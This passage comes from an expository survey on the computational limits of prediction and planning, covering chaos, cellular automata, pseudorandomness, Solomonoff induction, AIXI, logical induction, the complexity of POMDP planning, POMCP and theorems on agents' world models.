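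The construction needs infinitely many exact digits. Because each step can double a coordinate, an error in the thirtieth binary digit can reach the head after about thirty steps. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in 2012 that a little random noise makes the long-run statistics of such systems computable again. A laptop resists noise by correcting its errors, but it has a finite memory, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself. Strict undecidability therefore applies only to idealized machines, though checking what a real machine will do can take too long to be practical.

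### Can an agent compute its own horizon?

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines undecidability with chaos. It considers an agent that reasons by formal rules in a chaotic environment. The agent's horizon is the longest time for which its forecasts stay within a fixed error tolerance, whatever the starting state. The main proposition is that the agent cannot compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

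Ganguly asserts a relation to the halting problem but gives only a proof sketch, which omits the central step needed to show that a problem is as hard as the halting problem. That step is a method for turning any program into an instance of the problem, so that a solution would reveal whether the program halts.

His own formula also counts against the sketch. It is the horizon formula for chaotic systems with one extra constant, and it gives a time by which the error must have passed the tolerance. An agent that knows the constants can calculate this time and then has only a finite number of time steps to check, so it doesn't have to decide anything about an endless run. The agent might still be unable to check every starting state, or to find the constants for an unfamiliar environment, but the sketch doesn't prove either.

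The paper also relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The first is that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. The paper's version of this theorem only defines the word "incomplete". The paper then argues that such a system may be unable to verify its forecasts because it can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second theorem). But a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove other statements.

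Something like the proposition may well be true, since an arbitrary environment could contain a computer running an arbitrary program. But it would be a worst-case result, compatible with the fact that meteorologists routinely estimate how far ahead they can forecast. It would not support Ganguly's conclusion that long chains of reasoning inevitably degrade even in very capable systems.

### Systems with no known shortcut

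A forecast for a particular date may still require too much computation. Some systems have a shortcut and others don't, as elementary cellular automata show. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the cell's own starting value cancels out, so the cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away started as 1. The same cancellation occurs each time the number of steps doubles. After 1,024 steps, a cell's value depends only on the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places away, so one comparison replaces about a million cell updates.

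Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and no known formula gives the rest of the sequence. Stephen Wolfram, who described this behaviour in the 1980s, calls such systems computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting them is much faster than running them. The claim is hard to prove, and in 2019 Wolfram was still offering a prize for settling whether computing the nth value of rule 30's middle cell always takes at least about n steps.

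Computer scientists have a more precise notion, called P-completeness. Many problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time can be solved dramatically faster with many processors. For example, half a million processors can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one total remains. A problem is P-complete if it is solvable in polynomial time and every other such problem can be translated into it by a procedure that itself runs fast in parallel. If one P-complete problem had a dramatic parallel speed-up, all polynomial-time problems would have one. Most researchers doubt that such a speed-up exists, but nobody has ruled it out.

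Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110, another of the 256, is P-complete. If P ≠ NC, as is usually conjectured, no practical number of processors can compute a later row in a time that is tiny compared with the number of steps, though smaller savings are still possible. The result is about the worst case, because the proof uses starting rows designed to work like a computer. Some other rows are easy to predict. For example, a row of zeros never changes.

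Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15, where each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, the models soon learned to predict perfectly. They made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly throughout training under rule 54.

The researchers describe rule 30's output as "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation", but the computational limit was very tight. Running the rule for 48 steps takes 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do in a fraction of a second. The models failed because they had to predict the final row directly, without working through the steps in between.

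In a further experiment with rule 54, models that had to answer without writing out the intermediate rows seem to have learned about patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. These regularities aren't explicit in the rule, but they allow approximate forecasts without running it. Models that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse at first, then suddenly did better above a certain amount of computation, probably because they had learned to run the rule exactly. So an agent without enough computation to simulate a system may still predict part of its behaviour, but it needs to know more about the system than its basic law.

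### Sequences that look random to everyone

Pseudorandom generators are designed to have no regularities that an agent could exploit in this way. Exactly stated, a generator G with a seed of k random bits is pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time test D,

| P(D accepts G's output) − P(D accepts truly random bits) |

shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every power c as k grows. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a statement about forecasting: no polynomial-time predictor that sees all the bits so far can guess the next one noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

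This limit holds in the average case, because the probability is over random seeds: a pseudorandom generator's output is unpredictable for nearly every seed. By contrast, even though the halting problem is undecidable, it could be easy to tell whether nearly any program of practical interest halts. Unlike undecidability, however, this limit depends on the conjecture that strong generators exist. That conjecture is true only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs.

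One common pseudorandom generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key as its seed. Anyone with the key can predict every bit, but for everyone else the output is as good as random in practice. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. It must run about as fast with pseudorandom bits as with random ones, because otherwise its running time could be used to tell them apart.

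It is less clear how often natural systems behave like this, since systems such as the weather, unlike cryptographic generators, were not designed to resist prediction. But hiding part of a simple system's state can greatly increase the computation needed to predict it. When Finzi and colleagues hid h of the 32 starting cells and trained a model to predict four steps of rule 30, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with h. One would expect this growth if the model had to consider all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

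### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

So far the agent has known the rule. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn it from data. Every program is a hypothesis about where the data come from, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The probability of seeing a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

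M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all such programs p

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. If x is "01" repeated fifty times, the prediction strongly favours 0 as the next bit, because a program that prints "01" forever is shorter than one that prints it fifty times and then prints something else.

Suppose the data come from a computable process, possibly a random one, that takes K bits to describe. At each step, the error is the difference between the predicted and true probability of a 1. The expected squared errors, summed over the infinite future, total at most about 0.35K. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 347, so the predictions must become nearly as good as those of someone who knew the process from the start.

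The halting problem prevents anyone from computing M(x). Calculating it requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later. Running all programs for longer and longer gives estimates that rise towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how close they are.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. Each program q is now a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions a and returns observations o and rewards r. At step k, with a last step m, AIXI chooses

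aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. The other sums run over possible future observations and rewards, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. AIXI therefore compares every possible plan in every computable world consistent with its history. AIXI is incomputable because M is, and planning requires further computation.

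Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. It first searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will obtain. On each move it runs all of these programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl would always follow a program that printed enormous estimates. AIXItl performs at least as well as any program within the length and time limits for which such a proof exists.

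AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps to choose one move, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time limit for each program. With l = 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. A machine that ran 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years for each move, and every ten bits added to l would multiply this by about a thousand. Trying every program is therefore hopeless, but this doesn't rule out predicting well by other methods. AIXItl needs so much computation because its guarantee covers every environment, including those where no faster method would work.

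### Why general predictors must be complex

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable prediction method comes close to Solomonoff's in both simplicity and generality.

Any computable predictor of bits can be used to compute a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. Each bit in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the previous bits. For example, if it always predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 after a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a pattern that is easy to continue. A predictor that outputs probabilities does no better, because each bit can be the one it gave the lower probability.

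The program that generates the sequence built against a predictor is the predictor plus a short instruction to invert its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence or computes the predictions. If a predictor eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence built against it must have complexity above n, because the predictor never learns it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least n minus a constant. Predictors that learn all these sequences exist, and Legg shows that they need only slightly more than n bits.

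The theorem is another worst-case result, because it is about learning all sequences up to a given complexity. A predictor can still learn some sequences more complex than itself. For example, a tiny program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex the beginning.

Legg also proves that the sequences that require a complex predictor are impossible to compute in practice. If some program prints the nth symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, one short, fixed predictor eventually learns to predict the sequence. But this predictor tries all programs up to a certain length, as AIXItl does, and would be just as impractical to run.

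If an agent must predict quickly, a sequence that defeats it can also be computed quickly, by inverting each of its forecasts. There is no reason to expect a natural process to produce such a sequence, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor could.

The most general predictors also can't be proved to work. In any given formal system, beyond some n that Legg puts at around 1,000 bits, no particular program can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. If there were such proofs, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes, so that predictor would have a short description, which the theorem rules out. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems right for predictors with this guarantee, though it is still possible to prove things about less general ones.

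### What a limited predictor can get from its data

A measure of complexity that ignores running time can be misleading when applied to real agents. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method are both short, so its trained network has a short description. But producing the network from that description takes an enormous amount of computation, and the network itself takes up megabytes.

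The usable information that Xu and colleagues defined takes this into account. Let V be the set of forecasting methods that an agent can use. Each method f takes an observation x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each outcome y. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average penalty that any method in V achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for methods that ignore x.

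For example, let X be two fair coin tosses and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. An agent that can only add up a separate score for each coin and turn the total into a probability can do no better than predicting 50% every time, so its usable information is 0. If someone first computes whether the coins differ and gives the agent the answer, the usable information becomes 1 bit.

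Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on the direction of the forecast. Two large primes and their product determine each other, but if V contains only fast methods, the primes are far more informative about the product than the product is about the primes. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too rich, the error of an estimate from N examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many variables. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), V can be the set of methods that one particular language model can learn. The measure can then be negative for a single example, which means that the model would have predicted better without the input.

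Finzi and colleagues add a measure of how much structure there is to learn, which they call epiplexity. Among all probabilistic models that run within a time limit T, find the program P that minimizes

(length of P in bits) + (average bits needed to encode the data using P)

For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A million bits from a pseudorandom generator have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, as coin tosses do. Rule 54 produced much more epiplexity than rules 15 and 30 because its output was complicated but the models could learn it.

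The researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring the area under the training curve above its final level, or by using a slower, more rigorous method. For the same amount of computation, web text had the most structure and small images had the least. Over 99% of the images' information was random detail. A short simulation can also produce data with plenty to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this to markets, where a crisis simulator could teach a risk model that sees the simulated prices but not the code.

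These numbers depend on the networks used, and what has been proved is much weaker than what the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows with their length, but only as fast as the logarithm of that length. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't mean the structure is useful for any particular task.

### Probabilities for facts not yet computed

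An agent without time to finish a calculation can still have a sensible opinion about the result. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of the form "the 87,653rd digit of π is 7", since the result of a correct calculation follows from any statement. A perfectly consistent reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore already be certain of every digit of π.

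*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens this demand. Every day, its reasoner sets a price for each statement in a formal language, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the market if, across all outcomes consistent with the proofs so far, its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share every day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can exploit the market.

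Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and each day looks for prices at which this combined trader can't profit.

Suppose that a program takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. A logical inductor learns the pattern. For large n, it is nearly certain by day n that the output for n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the run won't finish until long after that day. If the price of this claim stayed too low, a trader could keep buying shares in it and collect when the runs finished. Where there is no pattern that a fast trader could find, the prices settle at the frequency with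 which the claims are true. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents.

Logical inductors can learn to predict whether programs halt. If a fast method generates programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns to each new one halting approaches 1, often long before anyone could run the program to the end. If the programs never halt, the probability it assigns to their halting within even a very long time limit approaches 0. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, because assigning a high probability to halting doesn't decide whether a program halts. If there is no proof either way about a particular program, the probability that it halts never settles at 0 or 1.

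These guarantees are worst-case results in the agent's favour, since they hold for every pattern that a fast method can generate, but they hold only eventually. They put no useful limit on how wrong the probability assigned to a particular statement can be on a particular day. The algorithm also cannot focus on the statements that matter for a decision, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

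## Planning when the state is hidden

Finding the best policy can take far more computation than predicting the results of any one policy, even when the agent knows every probability in its POMDP. The difference depends mainly on whether the agent can see the state.

### When the agent can see the state

An agent that sees the state can plan backwards from the end. Let V(s, k) be the most reward it can expect from state s with k steps left. With no steps left this is zero, and for every larger k

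V(s, k) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, k − 1) ]

The agent works this out for every state with one step left, then with two, and so on, noting the best action each time. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, this takes about 5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Richard Bellman described the method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s. It works because the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, not on how the agent got there.

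An agent that sees the state can plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but this is fast only when there are few enough states to list. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of building a sand castle, which has four states because the castle and the moat that protects it can each be there or not. Thirty such yes-or-no features make about a billion states, and 300 make more than 10⁹⁰, although a description of how each action changes each feature might still fit on a few pages. Littman and colleagues report that when a problem is given as such a description, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete, so every method takes time exponential in the description's length on some cases. Unlike most results of this kind, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

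### Histories and beliefs multiply

An agent that can't see the state has to use its history to choose actions. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so 20 steps allow 6²⁰ histories, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A 20-step policy assigns an action to each of the 1,048,575 observation sequences the agent might have seen before acting, so there are 3^1,048,575 policies, a number with about 500,000 digits.

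The agent could plan with beliefs instead, since its belief contains everything relevant from its history. But a belief can take infinitely many values, so a program has to round it to the nearest point on some grid. This is easy in the tiger problem, which has only two doors, because a single probability describes the belief. With more states, the rounding errors add up, so the grid has to be finer. If there are S states and the program rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/S, the grid has 92,378 points for 10 states, 69 billion for 20 and about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ for 100.

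Researchers call these two problems the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality. The obvious methods fail because of them, but a cleverer method might avoid both. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent does as well with a simple counter as with any other memory, because its belief depends only on how many more growls it has heard from one side than from the other.

### How hard planning is in the worst case

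A small puzzle shows why no clever method is likely to work in every world. Take a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". One condition is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The agent then declares each letter true or false in turn, and wins a prize if the hidden condition holds at the end.

If the agent could see which condition chance had picked, it would only need to get one letter right. Hiding the condition makes the puzzle hard, because the agent is then certain to win only if the same choices satisfy every condition on the list. Finding such choices is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

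Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the general problem is harder still. If some of the letters are also set at random and the agent sees their values, it needs a good reply to every combination. Finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Dobson and colleagues point out that this is true even if the probabilities never change over time and the observations contain no noise.

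Settling for a good policy instead of the best one doesn't make planning tractable in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), proved that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, such as half, in every POMDP. If the agent may react only to its latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy close to the best such policy unless P = NP.

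*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) shows that in some POMDPs, every near-optimal policy probably needs a description too long to be practical, however it is encoded. An agent might therefore be unable to store such a policy even if it were given one.

These are all worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and that the theorems only rule out a guarantee of such performance on all POMDPs. They mention a well-known maze in which the best policy needs one bit of memory.

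### Planning without a deadline

If the number of steps is unlimited, some planning questions are undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that runs forever and discounts later rewards has a policy that earns at least a given total.

Despite this limit, an agent can estimate the best total as accurately as it likes by planning for a finite number of steps, although the computation may be very long. For example, if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 5% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 20, and everything after the first 200 steps adds less than 0.001 to it. The estimates eventually settle the question unless the best total exactly equals the given one.

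An agent that only wants to reach a goal eventually can't ignore the distant future in this way. No algorithm can even approximate such an agent's best chance of success in every POMDP, as Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) recount in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*.

When the state is hidden, an agent may be able to get as close to certain success as it likes, even though no policy makes success certain. Suppose an agent that sees nothing can either wait or commit. It starts in one state, and each wait has a 50% chance of moving it to a second state, where it then stays. Committing in the second state reaches the goal, but committing in the first makes the goal unreachable. If the agent waits 10 times before committing, it succeeds with probability 99.9%, and if it waits 20 times, with probability 99.9999%. Each further wait raises the probability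 without bringing it to 100%, and an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal.

In this example it is easy to see that the agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty, but in general the question is undecidable. Asadi and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-complete if the agent's memory has a fixed size. Limiting the agent's memory thus makes it easier to determine what the agent can achieve, even though an agent with more memory might achieve more.

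### Observations that are informative enough

In the puzzle with the secret condition, the agent learns nothing about the hidden state until it is too late. Real agents usually learn something at every step. Golowich and colleagues asked whether this makes planning easier.

Their condition is observability. It compares any two beliefs b and b′ that an agent might hold about the state, and the observations that each belief would lead it to expect:

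Σₒ | P(o | b) − P(o | b′) | ≥ γ × Σₛ | b(s) − b′(s) |

If two beliefs are far apart, the observations they predict must also be fairly far apart. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far apart these observations must be. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5. A growl in the tiger problem has γ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

γ can be zero even if every two states look different. For example, a machine might always show a green light in condition A, always a red light in condition B, and either with equal probability in condition C. Each condition produces a different mix of lights, but an agent that is sure of C assigns the same probabilities to the next light as an agent that thinks A and B are equally likely. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when the agent can tell apart only pairs of states, assuming the exponential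 time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the satisfiability problem takes exponential time.

When observability holds, old information soon stops mattering. If one agent starts with the correct probabilities for the state, another starts with no idea, and both take the same actions and receive the same observations, then after t steps the average distance between their beliefs is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ. With S = 100 states and γ = 0.5, this guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 143 steps, and in most worlds it probably happens much sooner. A planner can therefore ignore all but the recent past and still do nearly as well as one that remembers everything.

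The condition places no restriction on how the world changes. Golowich and colleagues consider this its main attraction, because people often can't alter a system's dynamics but can buy better sensors. In the hungry baby example, a parent can't change how hunger develops but can measure how much milk the baby drinks, as Dobson and colleagues suggest.

### An algorithm that waits for the state to show itself

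Dobson and colleagues found a simpler and weaker condition that also works. An observation is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from that observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. A growl is 0.85-decodable, since the agent can guess that the tiger is where the growl came from. The machine with the lights is 0.5-decodable. The agent can toss a coin to choose between A and C on green, and between B and C on red, and it will be right half of the time in all three conditions.

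Blind guessing among S states is right with probability 1/S, so every world is decodable with ρ at least 1/S. The condition is useful only if ρ stays well above 1/S in large worlds. One practical advantage is that a computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard in the worst case.

Suppose that ρ = 0.5. The chance of guessing wrong seven times in a row is then at most 0.5⁷, which is less than 1%, so at least one of the last seven guesses was almost certainly right. The agent doesn't know which one. Dobson and colleagues' planner deals with this as follows:

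1. It keeps a record of the last L actions and observations, along with its guess at the state after each observation.
2. For each step in the record, it supposes that the state last revealed itself there. It then knows the state at that step and can use Bayes' rule to work forward to a belief about the present.
3. It keeps a probability for each of these suppositions and averages the resulting beliefs accordingly. Each new observation changes these probabilities, which also carry whatever still matters from before the record began.
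4. It rounds the probabilities to a grid. The record and the rounded probabilities together have only finitely many possible values, so the planner can treat each combination as a visible state and plan backwards from the end.

The proof counts revelations at only half the rate ρ, and at that rate it takes 17 steps instead of seven to be 99% sure of one. For a task of H steps in which the agent is willing to lose at most ε of the best total reward, the record has to cover

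L = (2/ρ) × ln(4H² / ε)

steps, or all H if that is fewer. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With A actions, O observations and S states, the running time is at most a polynomial times

(C₁AOSH / ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

where the Cs are constants. This is quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. To see roughly what that means, take a problem of size K = 1,000. The polynomial K³ is a billion, K raised to the power log₂K is about 10³⁰, and the exponential 2^K is about 10³⁰¹.

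No algorithm can do much better on every problem of this kind. Golowich and colleagues constructed observable POMDPs in which, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, even approximate planning takes at least roughly K^(log K) steps. The same POMDPs are decodable, so the limit applies to both conditions. (OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main idea of the proof for a narrower condition, and Dobson and colleagues generalized and simplified it.)

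The theorem explains why informative observations help, but the algorithm is far from practical. Consider a 1,000-step problem the size of the tiger problem, with two states, three actions, two observations and ρ = 0.5. If the agent accepts a total loss of one point of reward, the record covers 61 steps instead of 1,000. That reduces the number of histories from about 10⁷⁷⁸ to about 10⁶⁶, which is still too many for any computer to go through.

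### Planning by sampling

Practical planners usually sample a few thousand possible futures and ignore the rest. David Silver and Joel Veness introduced one of the best known, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), in 2010. It needs only a simulator of the world and not a table of probabilities. Before each move it does the following:

1. It holds a large collection of guesses at the present state, which serves as its belief. A state that is twice as likely appears about twice as often.
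2. It picks one of these guesses at random and plays out an imagined future from it in the simulator.
3. At each point in this future, it looks up how well each action has done after the same imagined history h, and chooses the action with the highest value of V(h, a) + c√(ln N(h) / N(h, a)). Here V is the average reward that followed the action, N(h) is the number of visits to the history, N(h, a) is the number of times it chose the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has seldom tried.
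4. When it reaches an imagined history for the first time, it adds that history to its records and finishes the game with quick default moves, often random ones.
5. It uses the total reward to update the averages for every history along the way, then starts again with another guess at the state.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the best average simulated result and receives a real observation. Its new belief consists of the simulated states that followed the same action and observation.

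In the tiger problem, suppose the planner starts with 1,000 guesses, 500 with the tiger on the left and 500 with it on the right. It listens and hears a growl on the left. When the planner simulates listening for each guess, the simulator produces a growl on the left for about 425 of the first group and 75 of the second. The planner keeps these 500 guesses, about 85% of which have the tiger on the left. This approximates Bayes' rule without computing the probabilities explicitly.

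Sampling avoids both the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history, as long as a small part of the possible futures is enough to find a good move. Silver and Veness used POMCP to play Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ possible states, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby things, which has about 10⁵⁶. Both games have far too many states for planning with a grid over the beliefs.

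They also proved that the planner's estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows without limit, provided its belief is exact. They gave no useful bound on how many simulations a particular problem needs. Dobson and colleagues count POMCP among the methods that lack either a good guarantee on running time or one on the quality of the result.

POMCP fails on some problems that are easy to construct. Suppose the only reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with three actions to choose from each time and no sign of progress. Random play finds the reward about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so a planner with a few thousand simulations will almost certainly assign every action a value of zero. Unlikely observations also cause trouble. If the real observation had a probability of one in a thousand, a planner with 1,000 guesses about the hidden state keeps about one,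 which may be wrong.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

POMCP uses an explicit model of the world. The agent that solves the tiger problem with a counter doesn't seem to need one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general doesn't require such a model, because the world is its own best model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. They meant that someone who knows only how the agent chooses its actions could reconstruct the probabilities that govern its world.

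The method in effect makes the agent bet. Suppose a robot can push a door, which sometimes opens. An experimenter gives it the goal of pushing the door 100 times and getting it to open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these results with its first action, and a competent robot will commit to the more likely one. The experimenter repeats this for each k from 0 to 100 and notes where the robot switches its choice. If it switches at about 70, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time without looking inside the robot.

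For the theorem, the agent must achieve every goal of up to n successive parts with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. Longer goals make the reconstruction more accurate, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

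The model's errors can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If P = 0.001, the formula allows an error of almost 0.005, or nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the state and never chooses at random. They assume that its world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. They prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so its choices don't reveal how likely each action is to work.

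The theorem is about what an observer can work out from a capable agent's choices across many goals, so it doesn't show that the agent consults its model when it acts. A gigantic table of the right action for each goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions too. Brooks could reply that this isn't what he meant by a representation. But the theorem does rule out achieving general competence without learning how the world works.

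### What an agent must remember

Two papers from 2026 extend this result to agents that can't see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows the agent to choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin on every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing.

The result applies even to an agent whose observations are always the same. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals concern the real states, not what the agent observes. A blind robot that knows how often the door opens can commit to the more likely result, then wander at random until it has bumped into the door 100 times, and so achieve the goal without ever knowing it. If the goals concerned observations, the agent wouldn't need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result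 might also fail if the agent lost reward for taking too long. The result is therefore a weak guide to what agents in hidden worlds need in practice.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets on observations instead. The agent is given a fixed sequence of actions and bets on whether a certain observation will follow. It only has to do well on average over many such bets, and it may choose at random.

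Suppose one agent in the tiger problem has heard two growls from the left, and another has heard three from the right and then one from the left. The latest growl is the same for both, but the first agent should be 97% sure the tiger is on the left, and the second 97% sure it is on the right. If they bet on the side of the next growl, each can win 83% of the time. An agent that remembers only the latest growl can't tell the two histories apart, so whatever it does, it wins only half of the time on average across the two. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent that does well on average can't have the same memory after two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

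Simple bets don't reveal exactly how likely the agent thinks an event is, because it bets the same way whether the probability is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for many different chances. Even then, the agent needs to remember only the distinctions that the bets test, so an agent that does well on one set of tasks may have forgotten, or never noticed, information that another set requires.

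Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, asks what an agent can safely forget. A planner for controllers with a given memory limit can treat two histories as one if no such controller could respond to the difference between them in a way that changes what happens next. Nixon proves that this merging loses nothing if the rewards depend only on what the agent observes and does. The guarantee doesn't extend to the usual tiger problem, where the reward depends on which door hides the tiger.

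### Memory and test scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In a POMDP, an unknown rule is a part of the hidden state that never changes, so a player that forgets what its earlier moves revealed has to rediscover the same rules.

A language model plays such games through a harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history the model can see. Suppose a model plays the same games twice, first with a harness that shows it only the last few moves, and then with one that also lets it keep notes on what it has learned.

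If a model reliably solves far more games when it plays a second time with notes, and nothing else has changed, the improvement comes from the notes. Testing every model with the same harness makes comparisons fairer. But if the harness provides little memory, a model's score may be well below the best it can do, because the agent playing the game is the model together with its memory.

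## Control by feedback instead of long forecasts

Someone balancing a broomstick on their palm can't predict which way it will be leaning in ten seconds. A small lean doubles about every fifth of a second, so in ten seconds it would grow by a factor of about a thousand trillion. No measurement is accurate enough for them to plan ten seconds of hand movements in advance (open-loop control).

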